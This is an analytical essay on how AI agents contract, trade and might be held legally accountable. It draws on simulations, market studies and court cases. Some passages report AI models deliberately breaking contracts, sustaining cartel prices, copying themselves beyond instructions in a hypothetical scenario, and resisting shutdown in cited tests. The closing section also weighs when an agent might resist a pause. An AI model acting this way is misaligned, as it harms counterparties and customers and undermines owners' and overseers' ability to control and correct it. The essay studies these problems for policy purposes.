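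Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box they carry across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because they could lose money or their job for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The paper is mainly about how designers can give an AI system the right goals, but an agent that performs a contract also needs to work out what the parties left unsaid.

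Gaps in contracts also bring back the hold-up problem. If a contract turns out to require something wasteful, the parties have to renegotiate, and whoever benefits from the old terms can demand payment for giving them up. An owner usually decides how to use a thing in situations the contract doesn't cover, so economists advise giving ownership to the party whose decisions in those situations most affect the joint profit. For AI agents trading on behalf of businesses, clear property rights would settle some of the questions their contracts leave open.

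### A catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) introduces a simulation called ContractSim, which adds the kind of uncertainty that CT-Bench lacks, such as unexpected changes in weather or prices. A customer and a caterer negotiate for up to 50 rounds over deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, with six payments alternating with five deliveries. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. In the stable versions, prices never change and every ingredient order arrives in full. In the most volatile ones, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3, up to half of an order goes missing, and stored ingredients spoil.

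Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine possible pairings and agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 attempts. In the stable and mildly volatile versions, the average contract benefited both sides in every pairing. In the two most volatile versions, it did so in only three pairings in one and seven in the other. A simple program that made gradual concessions, without knowing the other side's private information, found better deals than the models did.

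In stable conditions, an agent can judge a contract by adding up its prices and costs, but in volatile conditions it must also plan for bad luck. For example, the caterer needs four units of each ingredient to make two of each dish. If it orders exactly four units in the most volatile version, each ingredient has a one-in-three chance of arriving in full, so there is only a 1-in-27 chance that all three will. It can guarantee the first delivery by ordering eight units of each, but that doubles its expected bill from $24 to $48. A caterer that priced the contract at $24 a delivery could easily lose money.

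Better terms can reduce this cost. For example, a contract could let the caterer replace a missing pizza with two pastas, make up a shortfall in the next delivery, or accept a lower payment. The models rarely included such contingency clauses unless the researchers told them to consider them. Even then, the clauses they added did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

### Keeping the contract

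Nobody enforces a ContractSim contract. The only remedy is to stop paying or delivering once the other side breaks it. To see whether models keep their word, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that complied as long as they did. The models often broke the contract first:

| Model | Games broken first as customer | Games broken first as caterer |
|---|---|---|
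| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

Bad luck explains few of these breaches. A program that played the caterer and tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games, and the models did not become more reliable when the contracts were easier to keep. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

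The timing of payments made breach tempting. In one of the ready-made contracts, the customer pays $62 in week 1 and $68 in week 3, when it has received only one of five deliveries. The caterer can then expect only $50 more, while ingredients for the other four deliveries would cost about $96 at average prices, so it does better to keep the money and stop cooking. In one game, a caterer played by Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way and delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. As customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The caterer then had nothing left to withhold in return, just as neither side can punish cheating in the last week of the flour trade.

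The original instructions told the models to maximise their own payoff, so these breaches were arguably what their owners had asked for. When the researchers forbade the models from being the first to break a contract, or told them that a breach might lose them future business, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, and as caterers they earned substantially less than the compliant program. Without a court, an owner who asks for a more honest agent will therefore often earn less.

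### When a contract is worth having

Wyse and colleagues also ran CT-Bench with immediate swaps of chips, so neither player could break a promise later. Without any contract, the models achieved 81% of the maximum joint score, and both players gained on 20% of the boards where Red could finish alone. Coded trades raised the joint score to 84%, a smaller gain than the rise from 77% to 89% when players had to rely on promises. Natural-language contracts lowered the joint score to 73%. A contract may add very little for AI agents that can exchange data and money at the same time.

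When contracts help, the benefit depends on how they are enforced, and the two simulations model opposite extremes of enforcement. CT-Bench carries out coded trades automatically, while ContractSim has no court. Neither includes a court that is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so they cannot show how good a court has to be before agents keep their contracts.

CT-Bench lets an AI system interpret agreements. The judge was the larger Qwen model, which was also used as a player. As judge it had no stake in the result, and the researchers' software moved the chips, so this is still far from AI systems running enforcement. Like the Cournot firms, the players pursued their own scores because they were told to, which makes the results weaker evidence about AI systems that own property.

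Both simulations also leave out anyone a contract might harm. They have only two parties, so a higher joint score is always an improvement. In Cleanup, everyone who depends on the river can veto the contract, but the mill's neighbours have no veto. A contract to switch off the dust filter and split the savings would still count as successful cooperation by the same measure. Better enforcement could make some harm worse, because software that enforced every contract would have held the vending-machine cartel to its price of $2.15.

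## What automated markets already show

Software already competes for money in markets such as stocks, petrol and rented housing, where courts work and ownership is mostly clear. Nearly all of it trades for human owners. Some of the trouble in these markets comes from unclear rights or undetectable breaches, as the models would predict. But some of the best-measured costs come from the way a marketplace handles orders, or fall on customers whom no contract protects.

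### A race to accept old prices

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within millionths of a second. Some are market makers, which publish offers to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 each, and public news then lifts their value to £10.05. Whoever accepts the stale offer before the market maker cancels it gains 4p a share, or £40. Everyone sees the news at the same moment, so the money goes to the fastest computer. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

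Sniping doesn't break property or contract law, because the market maker made an offer and has to honour it. The race to snipe exists because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

Money spent on winning the race is largely wasted because, like the effort spent on seizing goods in the earlier contest model, it mostly determines who gets the prize. Suppose six firms compete for £36 million of sniping profit a year, and each wins a share in proportion to what it spends on speed. In equilibrium, each firm spends £5 million on cables, microwave links and engineers, wins £6 million and keeps £1 million. Together they spend £30 million competing for £36 million, and the public gets prices that adjust a few millionths of a second sooner. As in the contest model, no firm can gain by cutting back alone.

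Researchers had struggled to measure these races because ordinary market data records only the winners. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used messages traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including attempts to buy or cancel that came too late. Their sample covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

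"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, to act first on the same trading opportunity in the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races, often at the expense of slower firms outside the top six.

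Market makers have to recover their losses from sniping, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and other investors pay for it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They also estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, though they extrapolate this from nine weeks of data on one exchange. They accept that the move from human traders to computers has made trading cheaper overall, so the race wastes part of that gain.

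### Changing how the exchange works

Changing how the exchange handles orders might help here, though more secure property rights would not. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at a single price.

This weakens the incentive to be fast in two ways. First, a market maker that hears the news can cancel its stale offer at any point before the interval ends, so a rival that is 5 millionths of a second faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, a 1 in 20,000 chance. Second, if the market maker fails to cancel in time, several snipers have to outbid each other for the same 1,000 shares in the same auction. This pushes the price from £10.01 towards £10.05, so most of the £40 goes back to the market maker.

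The 17% saving is a calculation, not a trial result. Exchanges may also be reluctant to run a trial, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. A marketplace can therefore profit from a flaw in its design while its customers bear the cost.

The programs in these races are much simpler than modern AI agents, but the finding probably carries over. The waste comes from serving whoever arrives first, and cleverer competitors would only race harder. If a website sold its last load of flour to the first agent that asked, every bakery would have a reason to pay for a faster agent.

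### Secure ownership and a queue for sale

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, kept by many computers. On blockchains such as Ethereum, nobody can move an owner's digital money without a secret key that only the owner should have, and programs called smart contracts carry out trades automatically. For the transfers a blockchain records, this looks like almost perfect enforcement, because it doesn't rely on bailiffs or on judges who could be bribed.

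Bots still take money from other users by controlling the order of trades. Many trades go through a pool, a smart contract that holds two assets and sets the price by a formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and the formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. A trader who pays in $10,000 brings the pool's dollars to $110,000, so its tokens must fall to 909.1, and the trader receives the other 90.9.

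Other users can often see the trade while it waits in the queue. A bot can then do the following:

1. It pays $10,000 into the pool first and receives the 90.9 tokens.
2. The trader's $10,000 goes in next and buys only 75.8 tokens, because the bot has raised the price.
3. The bot sells its 90.9 tokens back to the pool for about $11,800.

Before fees, the bot makes $1,800 and the trader gets 17% fewer tokens. Users call this a sandwich attack. Traders can limit this loss by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but the bot can still push them down to that minimum.

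The blockchain protected everyone's ownership throughout, but it gave the trader no right to a place in the queue. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can sell places to the highest bidder. Bots compete for those places, so much of their profit goes to the people who run the queue. Some trading services on Ethereum now collect orders and settle them at a common price, a remedy economists also propose for stock exchanges. Others hide orders until they go through.

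The assembler's position is also relevant to AI systems that run enforcement. The assembler cannot forge signatures or empty accounts, but it profits from a minor administrative power that the rules don't restrict. An AI system that kept a market's records could profit in the same way without violating any property right.

### When the code permits what a court might not

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used one of his accounts to sell another a large number of contracts that would gain value if the platform's own token rose. He then bought that token on several exchanges until its price rose more than tenfold. The software counted his paper profit as collateral and let him borrow about $110 million, most of what other customers had deposited. The token soon crashed, and he had no reason to repay.

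Eisenberg publicly described this as a profitable trading strategy and said he had used the platform as designed. He returned about $67 million after negotiating with the platform's token holders. US prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation, and a New York jury convicted him in April 2024.

In May 2025 the trial judge overturned the verdict. He threw out two of the three charges because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. On the third, wire fraud, he acquitted Eisenberg because the evidence did not show that he had lied to the platform. Mango Markets had no rule against manipulation, and borrowers did not have to promise to repay.

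The software checked whether the collateral was worth enough at that moment, and it was. But the court needed a false statement, which is hard to find when customers don't have to tell the platform anything. Depositors had trusted the code to replace the vague promises of an ordinary loan agreement, such as a promise to deal honestly, which a prosecutor could have used. Like the contract in the previous section, this arrangement had gaps, but there was no customary understanding to fill them. A capable AI agent searching hundreds of platforms could find similar gaps much faster than one trader did.

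### Petrol stations that match every price cut

Pricing software can hurt customers even when nobody exploits a flaw. Germany requires petrol stations to report price changes. Websites show the prices to drivers, and rivals' software can read them too.

That can make price cuts pointless. Suppose two stations each sell 3,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €300. One cuts its price by a cent and attracts 1,000 litres of the other's business, which raises its daily profit to €360. If the other takes a week to match the cut, the first station gains €420 before both settle at €270 a day. If the other's software matches the cut within five minutes, the first station gains about 20 cents and then loses €30 a day, so it will leave its price unchanged.

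Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect after such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in four measures, including how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

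Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore estimated the software's effect from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they took as a sign that the brand's headquarters was promoting it. Adoption raised profit margins by about 15% on average.

Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations with no local competitor. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with similar markets where none had. Stations in markets where all had adopted also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, while their response to price rises did not change.

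This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. Clark and Ershov don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product, and they found no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. In most countries each station can legally buy pricing software on its own, even if prices rise as a result, so drivers who pay more have no breach of the law to complain about. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag programs that punish price cuts.

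It is less clear whether the result applies to more capable agents. Hadfield and Koh review research in which simple learning algorithms collude partly because they explore too little. An algorithm that tries a low price a few times, does badly and never tries it again may settle on a high price by mistake. In one study, forcing the algorithms to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. A better learner might avoid that mistake, but it might also recognise why high prices are profitable and maintain them on purpose, as the models in the vending-machine simulations did. The arithmetic of instant price-matching applies to both simple and more capable learners.

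### The rent-pricing cases

American landlords used software from RealPage to set rents. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices. RealPage also hosted meetings where, according to the complaint, competing managers shared sensitive information.

Prosecutors had much more evidence here than in the petrol station case, because landlords had signed up with a common supplier and handed over data they would normally keep from each other. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, because the competitors coordinate through a central firm without having to speak to one another.

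Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it sets a rent. It can train on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and it cannot model local effects in areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

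Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented at properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had fixed rents.

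So the law detected and changed the conduct, but the penalty may have been too small to deter the next firm. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms had cost American renters about $3.8 billion in 2023 alone. That estimate depends on a model and does not cover exactly the same landlords. But if it is even roughly right, the $360 million fund, which covers seven years of rent, recovers only a small part of the gain. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's commentary on the federal settlement, told landlords they could continue mostly as before.

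The most useful part of the outcome may be the limits on data, which work more like a change in market design than like a fine. A program that has no access to what a competitor charged last week will find it harder to coordinate with that competitor, even if its owner wants it to. But the limits apply to private data, so they would not affect the petrol stations, whose prices are public by law.

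### AI agents that buy and sell real goods

The software in these cases did one narrow job. Trials with general-purpose AI agents are smaller and more recent. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small shop in its office in an experiment called Project Vend. Customers talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it lost money over about a month. In a later phase, it favored a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Property law could not have saved the shop, because its main problem was the agent's poor business judgment.

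Agents did better at haggling later that year. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, bargained and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that the trades left many people better off.

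Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which no goods actually changed hands. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

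The people with Haiku, the weaker agent, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A court could not help people with weaker agents, because their agents agreed to every price and the sellers owned what they sold, but a marketplace might help them by displaying recent prices for similar goods.

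Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. This is mild evidence that owners won't race to send the toughest negotiator, at least while they can only instruct an agent and not choose its preferences more directly.

Project Deal provides very little evidence about enforcement. The traders had little reason to cheat, because they were colleagues who would see each other the next day, the sums were small, and Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place.

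### Who may send an agent into a shop

Amazon and Perplexity are disputing whether an agent may enter the market at all. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human user, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising.

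Amazon relied mainly on a federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court reversed the order on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system, and its opinion called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

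MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place in September. The court had also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon then turned to contract. It began blocking Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta, on the evening of 20 September and filed a new complaint against Perplexity the next day. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent had breached conditions they had agreed to. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

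The law has not settled whether Amazon may exclude agents, and Coase thought this kind of right had to be settled before the parties could bargain over it. If Amazon may exclude agents, Perplexity or its customers can offer to pay for entry. If customers may send any agent they like, Amazon has to accept those agents or offer customers something better. Until courts decide, each side has reason to spend money on lawyers and technical barriers instead of on a deal.

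Even a clear right to exclude agents would be hard to enforce. Search Engine Journal notes that visits by AI browsers such as Comet often look the same as visits by an ordinary person. Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself, though Amazon evidently recognises the agent well enough to block it. Requiring agents to identify themselves would make breaches easier to detect, but it would also help shops turn away agents that find customers a lower price elsewhere. The cheap bargaining that Shahidi and colleagues hope for depends on agents being able to visit many sellers, which large sellers may not want.

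The decision also depends on how Comet works. The judges noted that a more autonomous agent, or one that contacted Amazon's computers directly, might lead to a different result. A developer could therefore lose this protection by giving its agent more independence from the customer.

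## Whether existing law can hold AI agents to account

The appeals court followed the ordinary legal view when it treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool. Under that view, an AI system is property, so it cannot own anything or owe money. Its contracts bind the people or companies behind it, who may also have to pay for any damage it does. This works well as long as a court can find them and they have enough money to pay, but AI agents make both conditions harder to meet.

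### Contracts with no human involved

American law recognized contracts made by software long before companies sold AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or knew about the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract just because a program made it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

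If the bakery's agent orders 500 sacks of flour instead of 50, the bakery will therefore probably have to pay for 500, unless the mill had reason to know that the order was a mistake. The 1999 Act lets a person who mistypes an order to someone else's program cancel it in some circumstances, but it does not give that right to a business whose own program made the error.

The drafters of the Act were thinking of simple programs. They said in their commentary that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules. A person who buys for the bakery can bind it only to deals within the authority the bakery gave, or appeared to give. It is less clear how that limit applies to software with a very general instruction, and Hadfield and Koh expect lawmakers will need new rules.

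Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is not a legally accurate term, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot consent to act for someone, hold property or serve as trustees.

### Who pays for the damage

A person who tells an agent to commit fraud is liable for the fraud. A business can also be liable for what its software does without being told to. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US judge let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies AI software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using the software. *Law at the Speed of AI*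 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases.

Developers may be liable for defective products too. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a security weakness can count as a defect.

The earlier worry that owners cannot foresee what their agents will do may be less serious than it sounds. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts usually ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. News reports have described agents that exceeded their instructions and did irreversible damage, so a business that deploys one today can hardly claim that it could not foresee this kind of harm.

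Hacking leaves a larger gap. If a criminal hijacks the mill's agent and empties a customer's account, the mill and the developer are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for example through poor security, and the criminal may be impossible to find. McCullagh thinks this justifies considering compulsory insurance or strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness.

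### Bans on AI personhood, and a bill in Argentina

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

These bans may matter less than they seem to, because the law already lets companies own property and make contracts. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a company through the company's operating rules. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed statutes for organisations that govern themselves partly through code. If an AI system ran such a company, the company would hold the rights and the system would decide how to use them.

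In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to create a new category of company for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "non-human corporations" could hold assets and sign contracts without any human shareholders.

Even the most autonomous version of Argentina's proposed AI-run companies would need some humans, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. A human representative would sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it would do little for someone the company harmed years later.

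Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that a Senate committee resumed debate on the bill in August. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts warned in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) that it would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity.

### What a penalty needs

A penalty deters misconduct only if someone can detect the breach and identify the offender, the offender has something to lose, and an authority can take it. A bakery that runs an AI agent meets these conditions about as well as any other business, although detection may be harder when the agent makes thousands of deals a day. The agent itself meets almost none of them. It has no legal name or bank account, and it may exist for only a few minutes.

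Some lawyers see no problem with holding people, rather than AI agents, to account. Jack Balkin of Yale has argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disagrees, comparing an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a violent rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason to hold back, even though they are best placed to prevent the attack. Similarly, an owner can choose and instruct an AI agent carefully but still be unable to check its every decision, because constant checking would cost more than the agent saves.

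The comparison works only if AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents can do this without fear or consciousness, because an agent that pursues a goal will avoid whatever makes the goal harder to reach, including losing its money or computing power. The Cournot firms did respond to fines, but an agent that can reach its goal without money would have less reason to respond to them.

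### Copies and swarms

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. A man lets his AI agent fix his slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions. The logs show that an agent calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody claims that agent.

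To punish a human for what an AI agent does, investigators have to trace the act to whoever was behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. To deter the AI agents directly, a court would also need "thick" identity, which means knowing which models and copies share the same goals, so that it can penalize whatever made the decision.

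They explain why this matters with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Betty commits crimes and courts always blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can seize it, so a court would have to punish both twins to deter them.

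Copies of the mill's agent could resemble either pair. If twenty copies all want the mill to make money, deleting the one that shipped bad flour barely sets back that goal, because nineteen are left to pursue it. If each copy cares only about its own task and stops running tonight, a fine next month won't deter it.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told they were the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The models may also have been reacting to a dramatic prompt, so I would not base a legal rule on these results.

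### Registering agents

Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every agent that makes a contract to be registered to a human or company that answers for it. States have long used legal identity for such purposes, as when the Qin state in China imposed surnames on its people over two thousand years ago so that it could tax and conscript them. Current technical standards can confirm that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but they don't establish who is legally responsible for it, as Blycha and colleagues note.

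Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the digital keys that prove an agent is acting for the company. The agent with the main key could give others limited permissions. For example, one copy of the mill's agent might be allowed to spend $100 on sacks, while another could only look up prices. A supplier's software could check the permission in a fraction of a second. Anything done with a valid key would count as the company's act, so the mill could not escape a debt by blaming a copy.

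They argue that this would solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to read an AI system's mind. The agent with the main key needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it will share control only with agents that have the same goals. If it chooses badly, the others will waste the money and the company will fail. Each surviving company should therefore behave as if it had a single set of goals, and a fine on it would hurt every agent that controls it.

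This is plausible but untested. It depends on agents being unable to get resources elsewhere. An agent that could steal computing time would have less reason to protect the company's assets. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic's October 2026 report that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Registration would also have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a deal. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to show their credentials and businesses to check them. Businesses that failed to check would share liability for the harm. This would make offenders easier to identify but would not ensure that they could pay damages.

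### An agent with almost nothing to lose

Suppose a company runs 100 delivery agents. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing an accident that costs a stranger $1 million, and a $500 safety check per agent would prevent it. The check is worth buying because it avoids an expected $1,000 of harm.

The company has $10,000 of capital for each agent, or $1 million in total. If one agent causes an accident, the victim can collect the full $1 million. The company therefore expects to save about $1,000 per agent by buying the check, and it does so.

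Now suppose the owner moves each agent into a separate company with $10,000. A victim can collect only $10,000, so the check saves the owner an expected $10 and is no longer worth $500. The agents, the total capital and the danger to strangers have not changed. Putting five agents in each company would help very little, because a victim could still collect only $50,000.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes this problem in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Since AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their activity among many of them, which makes capital requirements for each entity ineffective. He proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control. In the example, the victim could then collect from all 100 companies, so the owner would once again buy the safety check.

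The A-corp would be vulnerable to the same trick. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. They expect the cost of registering and funding new companies to discourage splitting. But if registration cost $100 a year, the owner in the example would pay $10,000 to register 100 companies and avoid $50,000 of safety checks. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has far too little capital, but the victim has to persuade them first. Automatically adding up liability across an owner's companies would be more reliable, provided the registry shows who really owns each one.

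Compulsory insurance could also help. An insurer that expected to pay $1,000 a year in claims for an unchecked agent would charge at least that much. If it offered a large enough discount for checked agents, the owner would buy the $500 check, however many companies there were. The insurer would need a way to verify that the check had been done.

### One defect in thousands of agents

Insurance works because accidents usually happen at different times. Suppose 10,000 businesses each run one of these unchecked agents. If the accidents are independent, there will be about ten a year, costing $10 million in total, and an insurer can cover them by collecting a little over $1,000 from each business.

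But if all 10,000 agents run on the same model, a single defect might cause them all to have accidents at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each year. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year when it happens the bill is $10 billion. An insurer that had collected only $10 million a year could not pay it.

Capital rules may not fix this. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. The defect occurs in only 0.1% of years, so an insurer could meet that standard without holding any capital to cover it. Zucca warns that such rules can leave almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

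The developer is in the best position to prevent a shared defect, because a bakery can't inspect the inside of a model. Suppose the developer could remove the defect by spending $5 million a year on testing. If the businesses have only $10,000 each, they can pay $100 million of the $10 billion, leaving $9.9 billion unpaid. If the developer is liable for 5% of the remainder, testing would reduce its expected liability by only $495,000 a year, so it would not spend the $5 million.

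The 5% figure comes from finance, where a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors often has to keep 5% of the risk so that it has some reason to care about their quality. Zucca concludes that AI developers would need to bear nearly all the loss that their customers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work they do, they would have to bear the full harm that their defects cause. In the example, bearing just over half would give the developer reason to spend $5 million on testing, but not $9 million on a programme that was also worth buying.

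Developer liability seems the most useful remedy for shared defects, because it puts the cost on a company that can fix them. But it works only if the developer can pay. Zucca would require developers to hold capital for this purpose. This requirement would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad that releases a model for anyone to download. A court also might not be able to tell whether the harm came from the original model or from someone's changes to it.

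### Records an agent would not want to lose

An agent without money may still have a reputation. The law professor Wulf Kaal argues that a good record gives an agent something to lose, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). The threat of losing that record deters misconduct less if an honest agent might lose it anyway, through a mistake or because someone profits from destroying it.

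Suppose an agent's record is worth $10,000 in future business. The agent could gain $3,000 by cheating, with a 50% chance of being caught and losing the record. Cheating costs it an expected $5,000, so it stays honest. But if there is also a 50% chance that someone will wrongly destroy the record, the record is worth only $5,000 to an honest agent. Cheating then costs an expected $2,500, which is less than the $3,000 gain. With these numbers, cheating becomes profitable once the chance of wrongful destruction passes 40%.

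Whoever keeps the records therefore needs supervision, as the medieval judge did, so Kaal emphasizes who can stop someone from wrongfully destroying a record.

He also applies the idea to switching agents off. An agent may accept a temporary pause if it expects to get its record back afterwards and would lose that record if caught resisting. This works only if enough of what the agent wants can wait. If the pause might never end, the agent has less to gain by cooperating and may do better by resisting.

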